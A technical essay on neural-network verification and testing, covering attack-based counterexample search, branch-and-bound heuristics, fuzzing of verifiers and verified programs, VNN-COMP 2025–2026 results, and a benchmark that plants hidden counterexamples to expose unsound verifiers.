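VeriX and ViTaX certify opposite sets, which makes them easy to compare wrongly. VeriX certifies that the answer stays the same when pixels outside its explanation change, so a smaller explanation gives a stronger guarantee, whereas ViTaX certifies that the answer stays the same when pixels inside its set change, so a smaller set means that fewer pixels may vary. A random order can produce a large certified set by putting harmless background pixels first. Ordering by saliency produces a smaller set of pixels that are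 more likely to matter. The proof covers what happens when those pixels change, but the claim that they are the important ones rests on the gradient.

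## Attacks, fuzzing and partial proofs

A counterexample refutes a specification once replaying it on the network confirms the violation, but failed attacks don't prove that the specification holds, however many there are. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, explain that an attack tries inputs one at a time and can never get through infinitely many, whereas branch and bound has a finite number of cases to resolve.

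A one-input example shows how an attack can miss. Take

m(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − 1000·|x − 0.3|), for x between 0 and 1.

The margin is 1 except between 0.299 and 0.301, where it dips to −1. All the counterexamples lie within 0.0005 of 0.3. The gradient is zero outside the dip, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. A random start has a 0.2% chance of landing in the dip, and a thousand random starts have about a 13.5% chance of all missing it.

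Suppose a verifier instead keeps halving the range, bounds each half with plain intervals and tries the midpoint of each open case. It can discard any half that lies more than 0.0005 from 0.3, so only one case is open at a time. The tenth midpoint it tries, 0.2998, is a counterexample.

### Attacks inside a verifier

Some verifiers run an attack before the search starts, to settle questions that have easy counterexamples. NeuralSAT does this with a random attack in the configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested. Others attack the open cases during the search. Charon, for example, attacks each region it examines. VERAPAK, which Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, splits a region and then attacks the pieces. It offers the one-step gradient attack (FGSM), PGD, and JSMA, which uses a saliency map to choose which inputs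 to change.

An attack that fails on the whole region can succeed on a small case. In the example, after nine splits the bounds have narrowed the search to an open case from 0.2988 to 0.3008, and about 91% of random starts inside it land in the dip. VERAPAK limits the number of candidate points per attack so that a hopeless attack cannot delay the rest of the search.

Fuzzers for neural networks can use gradients too. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, mutate inputs with FGSM and PGD as well as at random, and process specifications in batches on parallel hardware. They set the size of each change to a fraction of the input's allowed range in the specification, so inputs with narrow ranges change in small steps. Across six image classifiers and over 400 specifications, the batch version ran up to 40 times as many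 inputs per second as a fuzzer that handles one at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time.

Their fuzzer keeps an input for further mutation if it violates the specification or activates a neuron that no earlier input activated. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons activated so far, and even full coverage doesn't show that a network is safe. In the earlier toy network, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together activate both neurons, but testing only these two misses the violation of y > −3 at (−2, −2).

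### Visiting suspicious cases first

A verifier with many open cases has to decide which one to examine next. The textbook version of branch and bound takes the oldest first, which means working through the search tree level by level. Oliva, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, goes to the case that looks most likely to contain a counterexample. Its score for an open case is

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min,

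where depth is the number of neurons already split, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the case's lower bound and p_min is the lowest bound. Both bounds are negative, so a worse bound gives a higher score. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. The depth term is there because each split removes some of the relaxation's error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation.

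In large networks, the depth term has little effect on the score. At depth 20 in a network with 3,172 ReLUs, it adds about 0.003, while the other term can add up to 0.5, so Oliva mostly follows the lowest bound. But when Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 questions about one network, the average speedup stayed between 3.4 and 4.7, even though the score ignores the bound at λ = 1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from going deep early.

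Oliva has two variants:

- The greedy variant starts at the top of the tree and at each split moves to the half with the higher score, until it reaches a case that it has not yet split. It splits that case, bounds both halves and passes the higher score back up the tree.
- The other variant borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some unpromising moves early on and fewer as a "temperature" T falls. With probability exp(−difference in scores / T) it picks one of the two halves at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the higher score. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round.

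If the two halves score 0.6 and 0.5, the annealing variant picks the less suspicious one about 45% of the time at the start, 18% of the time after 230 rounds and almost never after 460. A proved case scores minus infinity, so neither variant revisits it while its sibling is open. The top of the tree scores minus infinity only when every case below it does, and Oliva returns "holds" only then.

The evaluation used 690 robustness questions about five networks, two trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and three on small photographs (CIFAR-10), with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that their baseline, the same verifier as Oliva but with the oldest-first order, could not settle without splitting. Oliva's greedy variant solved 539 and its annealing variant 510, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT, 307 for α,β-CROWN and 276 for the baseline.

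The paper's headline speedups for Oliva over that baseline, up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, are the largest ratios on single questions. The median speedup was about 2.2, and on the two MNIST networks it was between 1.04 and 1.17. On one MNIST question, the greedy variant took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The comparison with α,β-CROWN also needs some caution, because Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on an eight-core processor and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a graphics processor.

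Randomness helped on a few hard verification problems. ABONN, an earlier tool that explores the tree with a fixed policy, found no counterexample to one false specification, even when Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit. Repeated runs of the annealing variant, each with different random choices, found a counterexample.

Visiting suspicious cases first doesn't help if no counterexample exists, because the verifier has to close every case before it can return "holds", whatever the order. On true specifications, both variants of Oliva took about as long as the baseline.

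### Skipping steps on the way to a proof

A verifier can still save work on a true specification by computing fewer bounds. Along any path down the search tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive and the verifier can stop. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these stopping points, one per path, the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound finds each point by computing a bound at every step. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once without computing the bounds in between.

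If a path needs 13 splits, an ordinary verifier computes 14 bounds, including the one at the top. BMiner's exponential version tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, finds that the bound is positive at 16, and then finds 13 with three more tries, so it computes nine bounds in total. The gradient version extrapolates from the gradient, which is how much the bound rises per split. If the bound is −2.5 at the top and −2.3 after one split, it should reach zero after 12.5 splits, so BMiner tries depth 13 next.

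The skipped steps leave other cases to deal with. If BMiner proves the case where neurons A, B and C are all active, three cases remain:

- A is inactive.
- A is active and B is inactive.
- A and B are active and C is inactive.

These cases and the proved one cover every input, so the soundness argument still applies. A proof at depth 13 leaves 13 such cases, so BMiner looks for the shallowest proof instead of accepting one at depth 16.

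As with lookahead, the bound can fall after a split because α,β-CROWN may choose different slopes. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths in four of the five networks, but in the fifth this was true of only 72% of paths. A fall can send BMiner to the wrong depth and waste time, but a positive bound is a proof at any depth.

The paper's pseudocode returns "violated" when every neuron has a fixed state and the bound is still negative, without running an input through the network. This is safe only if the bound is exact, which it may not be if the multipliers are poorly tuned. Running the candidate input through the network before returning "violated" would fix this.

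Averaged over each network's questions, the gradient version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, and in the worst case it took 16.7% longer. The exponential version saved about 4%. Ren and colleagues also compared how many of 500 questions each tool settled:

| Tool | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, exponential | 366 | 8 |
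| BMiner, gradient | 373 | 12 |

These questions concern the same five networks as Oliva's own evaluation, and the two papers share three authors, but the ranking is reversed, with α,β-CROWN settling 371 questions and Oliva 328. Most of the questions that any tool settled here were true. Oliva's lead in the earlier test reflects the questions as much as the tool, and someone choosing between the two tools would want to know roughly how many of their specifications are false.

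### Ranking branches in concolic testing

Concolic (“concrete” plus “symbolic”) testing also has to choose what to explore next, but it can only find counterexamples. The tester runs a program on an actual input and records the conditions that decided each branch as formulas. It then negates one of these conditions and uses an SMT solver to look for an input that satisfies the resulting formula.

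Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, apply this to small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to classify images. In their toy example, one input has the value v = 2, and when the network compares two scores to find the larger, 6v + 6 exceeds 12. Reversing the condition gives 12 > 6v + 6, which the solver can satisfy with v = −3. That input changes the network's answer from class 9 to class 8.

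A run leaves many branches to reverse. Hong and colleagues rank them with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. They combine it with the number of conditions the solver would have to satisfy, since long lists take longer:

priority = (1 − α) · log₁₀(influence) − α · log₁₀(length + 1).

The priority affects only the order of the search. The tester reports an input only after running it through the original network and seeing the label change. It needs this check because the solver can't handle exponentials. The tester replaces each exponential with its value on the current input, so the formulas only approximate the network. For the same reason, running out of branches would not prove that the label is stable.

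The main test used 100 images and allowed the tester to change one of the 3,072 numbers in each image. When the tester took branches in the order it discovered them, it changed the label for 56 images, with a median time of 467.7 seconds. When it used the combined priority at α = 0.6, it changed the label for 60, with a median time of 230.1 seconds.

SHAP contributed little of this. The tester succeeded on only 40 images with α = 0, which ranks by influence alone, and on 60 with α = 1, which ignores influence and takes the shortest list of conditions first. The median time with α = 1 was 238.5 seconds. The reported times also leave out the calculation of the SHAP values, which could easily cancel a gain of eight seconds.

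Hong, Wang and colleagues' *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, an earlier version of the work, used different networks and a different set of images. On a one-layer transformer, SHAP ranking found 67 label changes, compared with 65 for the order of discovery. On a two-layer transformer, SHAP ranking found seven or eight, depending on the variant, compared with 11 for the order of discovery.

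The solver made a much larger difference than the ranking. Across five networks, concolic testing changed the label in 300 of 500 attempts, while a standard attack that uses only the network's outputs did so in 75. Setting the same chosen number to random values changed the label 1% to 5% of the time. Since only one number varies, a fine sweep through its whole range would have been a more demanding comparison and would have taken little compute.

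### Fuzzing guided by a proof

Proof-guided fuzzing is testing directed by what a proof has or has not covered. Usage varies, partly because "proof" has another meaning in software security. *PBFuzz* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses AI agents to generate a "proof of vulnerability", which is an input that triggers a known flaw, and therefore a counterexample rather than a proof that a program is correct.

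A verifier that runs out of time leaves a partial proof and a list of open cases, and a fuzzer can limit its search to those cases. In the example with the dip, nine splits leave 0.2% of the range to search. But if the proof is wrong about a region, the fuzzer never searches there.

Another use is to stop test runs that cannot succeed. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a particular line of a program, such as one that a developer has just repaired, but most of its runs go elsewhere. *BEACON*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues, stops these runs early. Before fuzzing starts, it analyses the code to compute conditions that any run must meet to reach the target. For example, if the target needs a length field above 100, and a run has read the value 40 with no later step that could change it, the fuzzer can abandon the run. The conditions may allow runs that miss the target but must never exclude one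 that would reach it, so they serve the same purpose as a relaxation. The fuzzer found 14 incomplete repairs of known flaws and eight new bugs.

This pruning depends on how accurately the analysis maps the program's possible jumps. *When Control Flows Deviate* deals with commercial programs whose source code is unavailable, and for these the map is often inaccurate. If the map lacks a jump, the fuzzer may abandon a run that would have reached the target. It then misses a bug, but it doesn't report a false one, since every bug it reports comes from an actual run. A verifier that dropped cases based on the same faulty map would wrongly return "holds".

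Fuzzing can also test the assumptions around a proof by running tests on cases the proof is supposed to cover. The code under test may be the verifier itself. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports fuzzing VerCors, a tool that proves properties of annotated programs. The inputs that crashed it included an empty list of named constants and misplaced annotations. A crash is much less serious than a wrong "holds", but it shows that the code can receive inputs its developers did not plan for.

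### VERAPAK

VERAPAK combines an attack, a verifier and a procedure for splitting regions. It represents each region as a box, with a lower and upper limit for each input, and keeps a queue of boxes it has not yet classified.

1. Take a box from the queue.
2. If the box contains a known counterexample, cut it up so that one piece isolates the counterexample. Send that piece to the verification engine and return the others to the queue.
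3. Otherwise, send the whole box to the verification engine, which answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".
4. If the answer is "unknown", cut the box up, attack the pieces, record any counterexamples and return the pieces to the queue.

The loop ends when the queue is empty or time runs out. It continues past the first counterexample because its purpose is to map the safe and unsafe parts of the whole region.

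Davis, Sha and colleagues set out to prove the cutting procedure because it stays the same whichever verification engine and attack the user plugs in. The procedure usually divides the range of each of the widest inputs into d equal parts. With d = 4, it cuts a 10 by 8 box into four strips of 2.5 by 8, and then into 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2.

They wrote a model of the procedure in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code must do and an SMT solver checks that it does. They proved that cutting M inputs gives exactly d^M pieces, all inside the original box, with no overlap except at the edges and with volumes that add up to the original volume. If the box has some width in every direction, it follows that the pieces cover it, which is the coverage premise in the soundness argument for branch and bound. If the pieces missed a point in the box, they would also miss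 a small neighbourhood around it, and their volumes would add up to less than the volume of the box.

The model replaces the plugged-in engines with an arbitrary choice of verdict at each step. The cutting is therefore correct and the loop ends whatever verdicts the engines return, even if every verdict is "unknown". But if an engine returns "safe" for an unsafe box, VERAPAK drops the box, and the Dafny proof doesn't prevent this. The model also treats any confidence between 0 and 1 as "unknown", so it doesn't cover the option of assuming safety above a confidence threshold.

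The proof that the loop ends in the model relies on a counter that limits the cuts to each box. Computers store the ends of each range as floating-point numbers, which have finite precision, so a range can be cut only a limited number of times. Davis, Sha and colleagues calculate the maximum and give each box that many cuts. For a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1 and cuts in half, the maximum is 149 for each pixel, or 116,816 in total. If every verdict were "unknown", there would be far more boxes than any computer could process, so in practice the time limit ends the run. Rounding alone might not stop the Python program, because halving the gap between two neighbouring floating-point numbers can return the same gap again.

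The model makes two more assumptions about the Python program, which Dafny cannot process. It assumes that the arithmetic is exact, although the program rounds, and that the library function argsort correctly lists the inputs from widest to narrowest. A wrong order would only make the cuts less useful. But if argsort listed one input twice, the published program would create boxes outside the original region, and a "counterexample" found there would prove nothing about that region.

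To test these assumptions, Davis, Sha and colleagues built a "contract-aware" fuzzer. It slides, stretches and shrinks boxes at random while keeping them valid, runs the Python functions on them, and checks the results against the properties proved in Dafny. It ran 100,000 boxes through each function and found no violations. The boxes were varied, with pairs overlapping by less than 20% on average.

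The checks allow a relative error of 10⁻⁴ for rounding, more than a thousand times the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number. A gap of 0.0001 between two slices near the value 1 could therefore pass. The fuzzer also allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁷ in the appendix), which could make the volume check nearly meaningless for images. A box of 784 pixels, each with a range of 0.5, has a volume of about 10⁻²³⁶, so pieces with half that total volume would still pass. Counting the pieces would reveal a missing piece, but not one that was slightly too narrow. The fuzzing is good evidence against gross mistakes in the Python code but much weaker evidence against small gaps.

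### Fuzzing a verified program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test of lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and its proofs in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original.

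The post's author had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, attack lean-zip over a weekend. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up when it learned the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 test files modelled on known flaws in similar programs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

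One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip that its developers had proved nothing about. Each archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the actual file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The largest n that a 64-bit computer can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around past zero to 23. So the runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean up to that date had this bug, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

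No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the runtime bug, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime, which is part of the trusted base, works. The fuzzers reached the runtime because they ran the finished program instead of reasoning about its source code. The clean result for lean-zip's own code is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence about memory errors, which the detection tools look for. The theorem is about whether the decompressed data is correct, and those tools would not have detected wrong data returned without a memory error.

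## How a failing heuristic shows itself

Fuzzing exposed the bugs around lean-zip because they crashed the program. A poor heuristic in a sound verifier usually makes the verifier run longer than necessary, without crashing it or producing a wrong answer. The user eventually gets a timeout, an "unknown" or an out-of-memory message.

### Signs in the search

In the earlier example with k idle neurons, a rule that first splits on the idle neurons increases the search from three cases to 2^(k+2) − 1. If the verifier takes the oldest cases first, the number of open cases in its log will double at every level while the lowest bound stays at −0.4. After ten levels of idle splits, 1,024 cases are open, and none is closer to a proof than the original.

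Every open case takes up memory. A verifier that works level by level must store about a million cases at depth 20, while one that follows a single branch down stores about 20. The same tree can therefore cause a memory failure in the first verifier and a timeout in the second.

Giving a verifier more memory often only delays its failure. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers, most from 2022 or earlier. With 3 GB of memory, one of them, nnenum, solved 1,754 of 2,500 questions about digit classifiers and ran out of memory on the other 746. With 30 GB, it never ran out of memory but timed out on 667.

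Another sign is that a verifier performs very differently on similar questions. Relusplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, deliberately creates such differences by adding unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. For example, if a neuron's input z always lies between 0 and 4, the ReLU is always active and returns z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but it contains two unstable neurons. If a verifier proves a specification for the original network but times out on the rewritten one, the function cannot be the cause.

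Verifiers sometimes leave questions unanswered for reasons unrelated to the search. On the CIFAR-10 networks, which classify small photographs, most failures of the five verifiers König tested without graphics processors were errors about unsupported network structures or errors with no clear cause. A count that combines these errors with timeouts is a poor measure of the heuristic.

### Poor order, loose bounds or a hard question

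A timeout can also come from loose bounds. Take twenty inputs, x₁ to x₂₀, each between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1 plus the sum of the twenty terms

ReLU(2xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ).

No term is negative, so the specification m > 0 holds. But the triangle relaxation loses 0.5 on each term, as in the earlier example, so the first bound is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9. Splitting on one of the neurons recovers 0.5, so the verifier cannot close any case until it has split on all twenty inputs. The inputs are interchangeable, so the tree has 2²¹ − 1 cases, about 2.1 million, whatever order the verifier splits them in.

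ReLU(2xᵢ) is always twice ReLU(xᵢ), so each term equals ReLU(xᵢ). A better bounding method uses this fact to get the exact bound of 0.1 without any splits.

Here the log would show the bound rising by 0.5 per level instead of staying flat. But a flat bound does not prove that the splitting order is at fault. In the earlier example, plain intervals give a bound of −0.9 on the half where x is positive, and no further split on a neuron changes it.

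To find the cause, one has to change the order and the bounds separately:

- **Same bounds, different order.** With ten idle neurons, splitting on x first reduces the tree from 4,095 cases to three, so the original order was poor. In the twenty-input example, a new order changes nothing.
- **Same order, different bounds.** In the twenty-input example, the better bounds reduce 2.1 million cases to one.

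Two experiments described earlier have this form. Li and colleagues changed the splitting score and kept the bounds, while Wang and colleagues changed the bounds and kept the splitting rule. Such comparisons should measure both the number of cases and the running time, because a rule that chooses better splits can still make verification slower if it takes too long to choose them.

If neither change helps, the question may be hard for every method, or both alternatives may be poor. The hardness results imply that no verifier can answer some questions within a realistic time limit, but no test identifies which ones.

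### Reporting unanswered questions

Suppose a sound verifier checks 100 specifications, proves 60, refutes 25 with counterexamples and returns "unknown" for 15. Then between 60% and 75% of the specifications hold, because each of the 15 unresolved ones may or may not hold.

Dropping the unknowns gives 60 out of 85, or 71%. This figure is correct only if the specifications with unknown results hold about as often as the others. That isn't guaranteed, because a verifier may be much better at finding counterexamples than at proving that none exist, or the reverse.

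Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for a set of questions with known answers, whose designer translated 100 random logic formulas into networks so that exactly 50 of the specifications hold. The verifier PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only nine of the 50 true specifications. Dropping the 41 unanswered questions would give an estimate of 15% for the share of specifications that hold. PyRAT's answers are consistent with any share from 9% to 50%, and the true share is 50%.

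The range can also change how two networks compare. Ladner and colleagues list two image classifiers of different widths among those behind one of the 2026 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN tried to prove each classifier's robustness on 10,000 test images.

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

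The results show that α,β-CROWN can prove more about the standard network, whose proved share is almost six points higher. But the ranges overlap, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two.

These ranges apply only to the questions asked. If the 100 questions in the first example were a random sample from a larger set, sampling error would widen the range by roughly ten percentage points at each end.

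### Choosing questions and tuning settings

The choice of what to verify can bias the results even when every proof is correct, as with the filtered images in the 2022 competition. For example, a smaller ε makes a robustness specification easier to prove and more likely to be true, because it covers a smaller region.

Tuning introduces a subtler bias. Suppose a splitting rule has 20 possible settings, each of which would solve 60% of all questions of some kind, and a developer tries them all on the same 100 questions. If the results are independent, the best setting will solve about 69 of them on average, by chance alone. Every answer is correct, but the reported 69% overstates the rule's success rate on new questions, which is still 60%. In practice, results for different settings are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Testing the chosen setting on questions not used for tuning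 removes this bias.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP limits tuning but does not prevent it. In 2025 the participants proposed the benchmarks and voted on which to include in the main track, so they knew the kinds of network in advance, but they had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final questions. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours per benchmark. Each benchmark counted equally towards the total score, however many questions it had.

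Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 questions. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once under an exact rule and once under a tolerant one. The exact rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the specification when the organisers rerun it. The tolerant rule allows an error of one millionth. They added the tolerant rule after finding that the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

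| Tool | Proved (exact rule) | Refuted | Wrong or missing a counterexample: exact rule | Same: tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions and left 124 open. All but one of these were in three sets about image classifiers: 71 in CIFAR-100, 27 in a set with short time limits and 25 in TinyImageNet. Its overall success rate was 95%, but 1,080 of the questions came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers that it solved completely. Without safeNLP, the rate is 92%.

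SafeNLP also produced the largest disagreement. According to α,β-CROWN, 433 SafeNLP specifications hold, but SobolBox returned "holds" 795 times. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. The organisers penalised only 21 answers under the exact rule, and SobolBox earned 6,950 points on the benchmark. Under the tolerant rule, they penalised 403, and it scored −54,170.

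Something similar happened on CIFAR-100, where NNV came first under the exact rule by returning "holds" for 190 of the 200 questions. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of these answers were wrong and NNV fell to last place. NNV probably used its mode for large networks here, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The penalty of 150 points does not make guessing irrational. A correct answer earns ten, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. In SobolBox, a heuristic decides what to accept, so a bad guess reduces the number of unknowns. Few unknowns are a good sign only if the verifier is sound. (Bugs can also make a supposedly sound verifier return wrong answers.)

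Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the specified set. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise another tool for answering "holds".

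The winner left 209 of the 3,373 questions open in 2026, about 6%, compared with 5% the year before. The main track had added harder benchmarks, so the increase does not mean that verifiers got worse. Two of the additions were a set of small vision transformers, on which α,β-CROWN settled only 125 of 200 questions in 2025, and a set of Relusplitter questions, of which it settled 171 of 220.

SuperSimple settled nearly half of the questions without splitting. Those questions do not test the splitting rule of a tool with similar bounds and a similar attack. Ladner and colleagues suggest using SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish modern verifiers.

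### Verifiers that fail on different questions

A ranking by total score does not show whether two tools solve the same problems. In 2025, for example, α,β-CROWN won and PyRAT finished third, but on a benchmark of indoor images PyRAT had 95 correct proofs and α,β-CROWN had 94, even under the tolerant rule. PyRAT must therefore have proved at least one specification that α,β-CROWN did not.

König's study, part of a thesis at Leiden University, measured this directly. It used 79 networks, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images each. The verifiers ran with their default settings and had an hour per question. Two measures describe what a verifier adds to a group:

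- Its marginal contribution is the number of questions that the group could no longer solve without it.
- Its Shapley value is the average number of questions it adds when the verifiers join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

If two verifiers solve the same 100 questions and nothing else, each has a marginal contribution of 0, which makes both look useless. Each has a Shapley value of 50, the average of the 100 questions it adds when it joins first and the 0 it adds when it joins second.

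Of the 2,500 questions about CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, Neurify solved 915 and VeriNet 841, the most among the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors. Neurify was the only one of the five to solve 119 of the questions, and VeriNet was the only one to solve another 31.

Among the three verifiers that used graphics processors, BaDNB solved 2,332 of the same questions and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB solved 1,188, but α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution was zero because each question it solved was also solved by at least one of the other two.

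Some of this has causes other than different search heuristics. BaDNB could not process some of the digit networks, and many of α,β-CROWN's failures on CIFAR-10 were unexplained errors. The verifiers also differ in their bounds and attacks, so the study shows that whole tools complement each other, but not how much the heuristics contribute.

When König analysed the 2022 competition in the same way, α,β-CROWN dominated the other verifiers that used graphics processors. König attributes the difference mainly to the small number of networks in the competition, 17 for this kind of question. The developers had also adapted their tools to the benchmarks. Even so, Marabou, which ran on ordinary processors, solved 36 questions about image networks that no other tool solved.

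### Running several heuristics side by side

A parallel portfolio runs several verifiers, or several heuristics, on the same question and stops at the first definite answer. König tested this without adding computing time, giving two verifiers half an hour each instead of one verifier an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 of the CIFAR-10 questions, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. All five verifiers that run on ordinary processors, with an hour each, solved 972 between them, nine more than the pair. On the digit networks, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817, only 18 more than VeriNet alone.

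A portfolio is most useful when it is unclear in advance which heuristic will be fastest. If k heuristics share a processor equally, the portfolio takes at most about k times as long as the best of them would alone. Suppose one heuristic takes 10 seconds on half the questions and 10,000 on the rest, and another does the reverse. Either one alone averages 5,005 seconds per question, while running both finishes every question in about 20. If one heuristic is always faster, running both takes twice as long as running that one alone.

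The same reasoning applies to completeness. A learned splitting rule may keep making useless splits forever, but a complete verifier that also runs a fair rule in parallel will eventually finish.

Running several heuristics inside one sound verifier adds nothing to the trusted base except the code that runs them. Combining different verifiers is riskier, because the portfolio is sound only if all of them are. If SobolBox were one of them, it could wrongly answer "holds" and end the run before a slower verifier found the counterexample. Letting the other verifiers continue after the first answer would expose some of these mistakes, but it would lose the time saved by stopping early.

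Heuristics that use the same bounds can also fail on the same problem. No portfolio of splitting orders would help with the twenty-input example, but adding one verifier with better bounds would solve it immediately.

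## Errors in verifiers and certificates that expose them

A verifier whose method has been correctly proven sound can still wrongly report that a property holds. Its code may contain a mistake, rounding may make a bound too high, or the deployed network may do its arithmetic differently from the one the verifier analysed. Better heuristics don't prevent any of these errors.

### When comparing verifiers is not enough

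The usual way to find such errors is to run several verifiers on the same question. If one returns "violated" and another "holds", running the counterexample through the network shows which is wrong. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) used such disagreements from the 2021 competition. The tool takes a network that triggers a bug and repeatedly simplifies it, for example by fixing all the ReLUs in a layer to their states on the counterexample, so that two layers merge into one. It keeps a change only if the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average, leaving developers far less to inspect.

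Comparing tools' answers cannot expose a wrong "holds" when no tool finds a counterexample. The 2023 competition included a set of vision transformer problems for which no entrant found a counterexample, and Marabou returned "holds" for all of them. Those answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoid the need for comparison by training networks with counterexamples they already know. For each of 26 small networks, they proceed as follows:

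1. Generate 20 random inputs with random labels, and choose ten of them to receive a counterexample.
2. For each of these ten, change every number in the input by at least 98% of the permitted amount ε, up or down at random. The new point lies near a corner of the permitted region.
3. Train the network to misclassify the new point, and at the same time to classify correctly every nearby input that an attack can find.
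4. Attack the trained network much harder than before, and drop any question where an attack now succeeds.

The two aims in step 3 conflict. If training makes the network confident in the wrong label, the error spreads and attacks find it, so Zhou and colleagues stop increasing the wrong label's margin once it reaches 0.01. Across four test settings, an average of 5.8 to 10 counterexamples out of ten stayed hidden with this cap, compared with 0 to 1.2 without it. The researchers also train on the attack points from up to 300 recent rounds, because training only on the newest points undid earlier progress and left no counterexamples hidden.

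Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained after the attacks in step 4, which included PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. On the two networks for which Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. Each network also has ten questions without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every specification is false.

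The counts below come from multiplying the paper's percentages by the number of hidden counterexamples in each network. Every "holds" counted here is wrong.

| Verifier | Wrong "holds" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
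| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers (19), tanh (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None (no support for transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | None (no support for transformers) |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and replaces the numbers inside the window with their average. auto_LiRPA treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it silently computed wrong bounds when the window moved by a different distance. Because the two verifiers shared this bug, comparing their results could easily have missed it. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect that its error comes from its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact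 cause is unknown.

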